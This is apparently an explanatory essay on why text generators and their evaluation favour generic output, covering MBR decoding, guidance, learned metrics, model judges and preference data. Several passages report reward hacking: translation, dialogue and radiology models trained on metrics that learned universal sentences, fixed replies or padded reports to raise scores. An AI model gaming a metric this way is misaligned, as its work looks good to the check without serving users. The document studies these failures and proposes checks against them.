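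Experiments by Müller and Sennrich fit this argument. When the training data included copied source sentences, MBR decoding returned a copy less than 10% of the time where beam search did so about half the time. When they tested a medical translation model on other subjects, MBR decoding also produced fewer hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source).

The most central sample can still be vague. Suppose the model samples the four replies about Saturday from the section on overlap metrics, such as "i went to the beach", along with "i went to town". The average F1 of "i went to town" with the other four is 0.53, against 0.49 for the best of those four, so MBR decoding returns the reply with the least detail about where the person went. MBR decoding can return the fragment "i went to", which had the best expected score in that example, only if the fragment is among the samples.

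Müller and Sennrich found a milder form of this in translation, where MBR decoding overused common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word seldom appears in the other samples, so it adds little to a candidate's similarity score.

The similarity measure also affects output length. In translation from Azerbaijani, outputs averaged 14.4 tokens with a version of BLEU and 15.9 with a metric that gives more weight to recall, while human translations averaged 15.5.

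*Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) proposed weighting each distinct sample by its probability under the model instead of by how often it was drawn. On four datasets, this method needed about half as many samples to approximate the model's distribution equally well. It usually improved translations, summaries, captions and descriptions of data.

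But in conversation, the change could bring stock phrases back. Suppose the samples contain "Not much" once and 23 different specific replies of the kind described earlier. Ordinary MBR decoding gives "Not much" a weight of 1/24, or 0.04. Using model probabilities raises that weight to 0.05 / (0.05 + 23 × 0.004) = 0.35. "Not much" shares no words with the other replies, so its score under word F1 equals its weight and also rises from 0.04 to 0.35. A typical specific reply's score falls from 0.39 to 0.26, so "Not much" would probably win. Jinnai and colleagues didn't test dialogue, but they had to correct a related bias toward short outputs.

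### Why MBR decoding raises its own metric

MBR decoding chooses the output with the highest expected score on a similarity metric. If the model's samples resemble the human references, that output will also score well against the references when the same metric is used for evaluation. Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose outputs and to evaluate them, with 30 samples per sentence.

| Translation | Beam search | Single sample | MBR decoding |
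|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| German–English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| English–Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 |
| Nepali–English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala–English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 |

MBR decoding did much better than a single sample, but it beat beam search in only two of the six cases, even though the same metric was used to choose its outputs and to score them. This overlap may partly explain those two wins.

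Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the advantage directly. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and applied MBR decoding with 12 metrics. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 14 language pairs. MetricX and BLEURT are neural networks that predict human ratings, while chrF counts shared character sequences. A lower MetricX score is better.

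| Decoding | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.58 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 1.35 | 82.3 | 53.2 | 21.0 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.61 | 77.3 | 57.0 | 27.1 |

On every metric, the translations selected using that metric scored best. Evaluating with a different metric doesn't fully solve the problem, because selecting translations with one metric also raises their scores on similar metrics. MBR decoding with BLEURT, for instance, also improved the MetricX score.

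Human annotators then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Overall, MBR decoding with a single metric was no better than greedy search, possibly because it chose fluent but inaccurate translations. Some earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR decoding, so the result may depend on the model and the metric. Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 samples by each of several metrics and chose the sample with the best average rank. The best combination of metrics clearly beat greedy search.

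This method requires a lot of computation. Comparing 128 samples with one another takes about 16,000 comparisons per sentence, in addition to generating the samples. Discarding the weakest samples first with a metric that needs no reference reduces this number, for example to about 1,000 if 32 samples remain.

### Filtering the data and controlling specificity

Filtering reduces the frequency of stock phrases in the training data. Csaky and colleagues tested it on DailyDialog. Their method needs no human labels, whereas adding information about each speaker's personality or the topic requires expensive annotation. But filtering requires retraining the model, and it removes a phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" even where it was the right reply.

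Guidance instead lets users set the level of specificity when the model generates text. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, trained a captioning model with the image hidden in half of the examples. The same model could then estimate both p(y | x), the probability of a caption given the image, and p(y), its probability without the image. At each step, greedy search picks the word that most increases

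log p(y) + γ × [log p(y | x) − log p(y)]

where γ is the guidance scale. Dividing by γ doesn't change which caption scores best and gives log p(y | x) − (1 − 1/γ) × log p(y). This is the mutual-information formula with λ = 1 − 1/γ, so a scale of 1 is ordinary greedy search and a scale of 2 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

Raising the scale from 1 to 2 lowered the CIDEr score from 126.1 to 78.6, but it raised the share of captions from which a separate image–text model could find the right photograph from 26.5% to 44.6%. In the examples, a "car" became a "station wagon" and "birds" became "crested cranes". People who write reference captions usually call a German Shepherd a dog, so more precise words can lower the CIDEr score.

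Guidance addresses the same cause of generic outputs as mutual-information decoding and has a similar fault. At a guidance scale of 3, captions were clearly less grammatical and repeated words. The model also has to compute each token's probabilities twice, once with the image and once without it.

### Random choices between ideas

These methods need a model that gives some probability to good alternatives. Post-training can concentrate so much probability on one answer that sampling rarely finds the others. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, get around this by moving the random choice outside the model. For a chat request, their system works as follows:

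1. It asks the model for four decisions that would shape the response, such as the setting of a story or the narrator's point of view.
2. It asks for at least 24 options for the first decision and picks one with a random number generator.
3. It repeats this for the other decisions, and the model sees the earlier choices each time.
4. It asks for eight overall approaches that fit these choices and picks one at random.
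5. It asks the model to write the response.

Variety therefore depends on whether the model can list different options and follow a plan, not on how it distributes probability. CLarGen also determined the content of a CT report before writing it, but by detecting findings in the scan. Gacha Decoding chooses at random, so it suits only requests that leave the choice open.

Geng and colleagues generated 256 responses per request with Claude Opus 4.8 and estimated the effective number of different responses. They counted only those that a language model judged to be of about normal quality or better. The table gives the results for open-ended chat.

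| Method | Effective number of different responses | Responses that passed the quality check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.84 | 94.8% |
| Asking for 32 varied responses at once | 7.87 | 88.7% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5% |

Asking for a list is much simpler and achieved more than half of the variety. But it worked poorly for stories, where only 19% of the listed responses passed the check, compared with 98% for Gacha Decoding.

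The method needed external random numbers. When Opus chose from its own lists without them, it tended to pick options near the middle, and variety on chat fell by about half. With external random numbers, the method worked even under greedy decoding. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS, switching from sampling to greedy decoding reduced variety on chat only from 10.08 to 9.62. Argmax decoding can therefore produce varied text if the randomness comes from the prompt.

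Each chat response takes seven calls to the model instead of one, and about one in five of Opus's responses failed the quality check. The study also compares responses to the same request, so it measures low variety more directly than it measures generic output. Choosing a narrator at random makes two stories differ, but each could still contain stock phrases that the model uses for every request.

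## Whether learned metrics and model judges favour generic text

Learned metrics can give credit to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, which corrects the best-known fault of BLEU and ROUGE. But a stock phrase can still score best. The expected-score argument holds for any metric that averages the scores of single outputs, so each learned metric also has some output that scores best on average against everything people might write, though that output isn't necessarily generic.

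BERTScore uses vectors from a pretrained language model to match each token of the output with the most similar token of the reference, and combines precision and recall as word F1 does. BLEURT and COMET are networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT takes the output and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence.

### Translations that suit every reference

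Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for weaknesses in such metrics by training translation systems to maximise them. They started with an ordinary transformer, took 12 beam-search candidates for each source sentence x, and adjusted the model to reduce

sum over candidates c of p(c | x) × Δ(c, r)

where r is the reference and Δ is larger when the metric gives c a lower score. This moves probability towards whatever the metric likes. The table shows how scores for English–German changed by the time each metric reached its peak. UniTE is another trained metric, here in a version that reads only the output and the reference.

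| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

(COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.)

Training on BLEURT raised the system's BLEURT score by 15%, but the system returned nearly the same text for many different sentences. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it returned the same German text praising a hotel's location and staff, and for another 386 it returned a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a".

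The training data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the system to produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT fails to penalize them because its training data came partly from similar text. The collapse did not happen in translation into English.

COMET, UniTE and BERTScore held up better. COMET's access to the source sentence can't fully explain this, since this version of UniTE had no such access. BERTScore compares individual tokens, so a text about a hotel has few close matches in a reference about something else. But a universal sentence could emerge in training only if beam search generated it, so the experiment can prove that a metric has this weakness but can't rule it out.

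### Scores based on probability

BARTScore uses the encoder-decoder BART to calculate how probable one text is given another, for example the output given the source. This brings back the problem of argmax decoding. The log-probability of an output y given an input x splits into two parts:

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + [log p(y | x) − log p(y)]

The term in brackets is the mutual information from the previous section, which measures how closely the output relates to the input. The other term, log p(y), is higher for common phrases whatever the input. With the invented probabilities from that section, "Not much" scores −3.00 and the dentist reply scores −5.52, although the dentist reply is far more relevant to the question.

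BARTScore averages over tokens, which can reverse this ranking. If each word counts as one token, "Not much" averages −1.50 and the seven-word dentist reply averages −0.79. But averaging also favours repetitive text, because it becomes easy to predict as it goes on. When Yan and colleagues trained a German–English system on BARTScore, its two most frequent outputs were long strings of "Mallorca!", which it returned for 278 sentences.

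BARTScore can also measure how probable the reference is given the output. A system trained on that version learned universal suffixes, which it could attach to a correct translation without lowering its score.

### Stock replies in dialogue metrics

In dialogue, researchers have fed stock phrases to learned metrics directly. The best-known target is ADEM, from Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. They collected human ratings of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations and trained a model to predict them. ADEM turns the conversation, the reference and the reply into vectors c, r and y, and calculates

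score = (cᵀMy + rᵀNy − α) / β

where training sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β keep scores roughly between 1 and 5. On test replies, ADEM's correlation with the human ratings was 0.44, compared with 0.12 for BLEU with word pairs.

Lowe and colleagues warned that people often rate generic replies highly because they suit many conversations, so a model trained on those ratings will do so too. In one of their examples, someone asks whether the oysters were worth the wait. People gave "they were!" 5 points and a vague reply beginning "i'm not sure" 3 points. ADEM, their learned metric, scored the vague reply higher, giving it 3.41 and "they were!" 3.09.

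In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Gupta and colleagues then gave the same reply to every conversation in a set of Twitter exchanges whose real replies humans had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Real human reply | 2.75 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |
| "I will do" | 2.69 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 |
| The conversation itself, repeated | 3.03 |
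| Human reply with its words reversed | 2.75 |

ADEM scored "Fantastic! how are you?" above the human reply in 87% of conversations. The other two stock replies scored below the human reply, by less than a third of a standard deviation. ADEM therefore doesn't favour every stock phrase, but it scores good and bad replies so similarly that a small advantage is enough for a stock reply to beat the human one.

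The formula shows why one reply can score well in almost every conversation. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a·y − b, where the vector a depends on c and r, and b is a constant. A fixed reply's average score over all conversations is therefore (mean of a)·y − b, which is highest for the reply whose vector has the largest dot product with the mean of a. If a hardly changes between conversations, that reply scores well in all of them. Sai and colleagues found that ADEM's reply vectors were clustered, with an average cosine similarity of 0.59 to their mean. ADEM encodes references with the same network, so a probably varies little as well.

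Later dialogue metrics scored replies using only the conversation, without a reference reply. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used six such metrics as rewards for BlenderBot on three datasets. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the most successful version of BlenderBot gave the same reply to everything, and in 12 of those 13, that reply outscored human replies.

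Most of the fixed replies were polite and grammatical. On DailyDialog, the metric MAUDE gave "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" a score of 0.985, compared with 0.898 for human replies and 0.664 for BlenderBot's replies before this training. On a dataset of emotional conversations, another metric favoured a reply beginning "I'm so sorry to hear that".

The combined score USR resisted fixed replies, and BlenderBot never settled on one when trained on it. But on DailyDialog, copying the conversation back scored 9.43, while human replies scored 7.90.

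Deriu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and kept the highest-scoring run, so an ordinary system would be unlikely to reach these scores by accident. But a team that uses a metric as a training reward unintentionally carries out the same search for high scores.

### Why single-output scores miss sameness

When a metric scores each output on its own, the average score can't depend on whether the outputs are alike. The same is true of human ratings of single replies. Suppose one service sends the same warm birthday message to a hundred people, and another sends a hundred different messages of equal quality. Any judge that reads one message at a time will give both services the same average score. A more capable judge wouldn't help, because a single message doesn't show whether the others are the same.

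Such a score can reveal repetition only when the repeated text fits badly, such as a birthday message sent to someone who asked for a refund. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while output variety fell by a factor of 6.5.

Set-level metrics compare all of a system's outputs with a set of human texts. MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into groups, and compares the share of human texts in each group (P) with the share of machine texts (Q). It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far P and Q each are from mixtures of the two. If human replies fall evenly into ten groups and a system always gives the same reply, which belongs to one of those groups, the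 divergence from an equal mixture is 0.45 for P and 0.60 for Q. The maximum is 0.69, so the MAUVE score would be low.

But if MAUVE is computed only from the outputs, it can't measure whether they match the inputs. Shuffling a system's replies among the messages doesn't change the set of replies, so it doesn't change the score. A system that answered every message with a random human reply would score almost perfectly. A perfect judge of single replies would detect that system, but it might miss one that gives every message the same reply, which MAUVE does detect.

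HUSE, which Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises both random replies and a system that always gives the same reply. People rate how typical each text is for its context, and the system supplies the probability it gives to the same text. HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that uses these two numbers to tell human from machine texts, so a score of 1 means that the two are indistinguishable. People give random replies low ratings. A constant system gives its one reply a probability of 1 and every other text 0, so the classifier can easily recognise its output.

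However, any system that uses greedy search also assigns a probability of 1 to a single output for each input, even if all its outputs are specific, so a low HUSE score doesn't prove that text is generic. HUSE also needs many human ratings and access to the model's probabilities, which closed chat services rarely provide in full.

### Model judges and probable text

Many teams now use a language model to rate outputs or choose the better of two. A model judge can process the input and follow instructions about specificity, so it could in principle penalise a vague reply. However, judges may favour text to which they assign high probability.

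Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which a person had compared two models' responses. They had eight language models judge the same pairs in both orders. For six of these models, they could calculate each response's perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token, so more probable text has lower perplexity. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the person chose the same side.

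Five of the six judges chose lower-perplexity responses more often, and in four of them this preference was stronger than in people. Additional tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges gave the same result. For most judges, having written the response themselves made no clear difference. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges may favour their own responses largely because they assign those responses high probability.

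Their figure for GPT-4's preference for its own text needs more caution. GPT-4 chose the same response as people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, and their measure of bias is this 52-point difference. However, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so a judge that favoured the generally better system and missed the exceptions would also show a large difference. The perplexity analysis also excluded GPT-4 as a judge because its probabilities weren't available.

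*Play Favorites* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues in which model judges also gave higher scores to lower-perplexity text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether the same preference contributes to low scores for text in less widely used languages. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability the judge assigns to each response, to measure how much this accounts for judges' preference for models of their own family.

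None of this shows directly that judges favour stock phrases. Perplexity depends on the prompt, so "Paris" has low perplexity as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" even though it is as specific as an answer can be. The risk that judges favour generic text is greatest for open requests, where a generic response can be more probable than any specific one. A direct test would have a judge score the same stock reply to hundreds of unrelated messages, as Sai and colleagues did with ADEM.

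Model judges can also agree poorly with human ratings in general. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B as judges on five tasks, including chatbot answers and travel plans. Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and people's was between 0.03 and 0.33. If there are no ties, even a tau of 0.33 means that the judge and the people ranked only about two thirds of the pairs of outputs in the same order.

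### Typical text in preference data

If people prefer typical text, a model trained on their choices will produce more of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and asked whether the more probable response, according to a base model, got the higher helpfulness rating. Their model of the reward is

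r(x, y) = true quality + α × log p(y | x) + noise

where p is the base model's probability. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. A positive α means that typical responses got higher ratings than their correctness explains.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences normally maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. With this reward, the best policy is proportional to

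p(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

Among equally good responses, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. In the "What did you do today?" example, "Not much" had a probability of 0.05 and each of 200 specific replies had 0.004. If we ignore the remaining replies and treat these as equally good, sampling returns "Not much" 6% of the time. This rises to 44% with γ = 2 and 91% with γ = 3. Preference training could therefore make random sampling behave like an argmax decoder.

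The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With β = 0.1, a common setting, using their estimate of α = 0.57 directly gives γ = 6.7. But for a response of 100 tokens, 0.57 times the average is only 0.0057 times the total, which gives γ = 1.06. On this reading, the bias would sharpen one-word answers strongly and long ones very little.

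Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. The more probable one may have been clearer or better organised, in which case raters were right to prefer it.

The timing also suggests causes other than preference training, since most of the increase in similarity in the open models that Fortier and Parikh and their colleagues examined came earlier, with supervised fine-tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the problem to instruction-focused post-training. When the task was to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases its logit was more than 14 above the alternative's, making it over a million times as probable. At temperature 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as probable.

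Zhang and colleagues found that models can still produce varied responses. Asking for five responses with their probabilities, instead of one response, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

### GREEN and the reports that repeated themselves

GREEN, a metric for radiology reports, uses a language model to compare a generated report with the radiologist's and identify matched findings and clinically significant errors. A generated report that describes a normal chest but misses a collapsed lung should therefore lose points, even if it shares most of its words with the radiologist's.

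Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, used GREEN in place of human preferences. For each of 80,000 chest X-rays, they generated four reports with CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model, and labelled the report with the highest GREEN score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then trained CheXagent on these pairs and used GREEN again to choose the training settings.

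With the most common training method, the average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, while radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text repeated or paraphrased what the report had already stated. The preferred reports in the training pairs had been only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, so training greatly amplified a small difference in length.

GREEN's formula is a likely explanation. It divides the number of matched findings by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. A report with three matched findings and two errors scores 3 / 5 = 0.6. If it repeats each correct finding and the language model counts the repeats, it scores 6 / 8 = 0.75 with the same two errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had reported a similar weakness in other model judges, which can prefer longer answers that are no better. It tests them with lists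 that repeat their own items.

Hein and colleagues responded by dividing a report's GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the reference's whenever the report was longer. They kept the original preference pairs but chose the settings by this corrected score, which reduced the average report length to 68.7 words. Reports from a newer model, CheXagent-2, grew only modestly even without the correction, perhaps because they had started out too short.

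They also tried BERTScore, a general-purpose metric, in place of GREEN and saw no such trade-off between length and score. They compared the two with a program that labels reports for 14 conditions. The average F1 of these labels rose from 47.9 to at most 51.7 with GREEN and 54.6 with BERTScore, although a radiologist who looked at three cases thought GREEN gave better reports. For CheXagent-2, GREEN did slightly better on the labels too, so which metric makes the better reward can depend on the model.

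Counting only errors is another way to stop rewarding padding, and Corbière and colleagues designed RadMatch to do so. But an error count can favour a fixed normal template over reports that contain real findings. It did so for most CT models because their unsupported findings outnumbered their correct ones.

### Checking a metric before relying on it

Ryan and colleagues check whether a metric's score falls when someone damages an output and stays steady when someone only rewords it. Both checks compare versions of one output, so a metric can pass them and still reward a system that ignores its input. The following steps test for that in overlap metrics, learned metrics and model judges.

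1. Score a constant output. A phrase written by hand may miss the weakness, as two of the three stock replies did with ADEM, so it is better to score many candidates against the whole test set and keep the best. Training a system on the metric is a more thorough search. This step catches metrics that reward one text whatever the input, and it would have caught the hotel sentence.

2. Shuffle the outputs among the inputs and score them again. A small drop can mean that the system ignores the input or that the metric can't detect the connection. Shuffling a set of human outputs in the same way helps to tell these apart. If their score hardly falls either, the metric is at fault. Where most inputs call for the same answer, the exchange should be between inputs that need different ones.

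3. Report common and rare cases separately. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are healthy. A constant normal report is right for all 90 and wrong for the other 10, so its accuracy is 90%. A system that is right for 85% of the healthy patients and 60% of the ill ones has an accuracy of only 82.5%. With equal weight for the two groups, the constant report gets 50% and the system 72.5%. This step catches systems that do well only because the usual answer is usually right, but it needs enough rare cases for a reliable estimate.

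4. Measure variety across different inputs. The simplest measure is the share of inputs that receive the most common output, or a sentence from it, compared with the same share for human outputs. This catches the sameness that no single-output score can detect. It has to go together with shuffling, because random replies are varied too.

5. Ask people which system is more useful, and show each person outputs for ten or twenty inputs from the same system, so that repetition becomes visible. For radiology reports, a better test is to measure how long radiologists take to correct the drafts and how many findings they miss. This step catches text that passes the others but doesn't help anyone, such as a varied report with false findings or one that makes each point twice.

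A metric that passes can still fail once a team optimises for it. The team should therefore repeat the steps on the newly trained system and include at least one metric that was not used in training.
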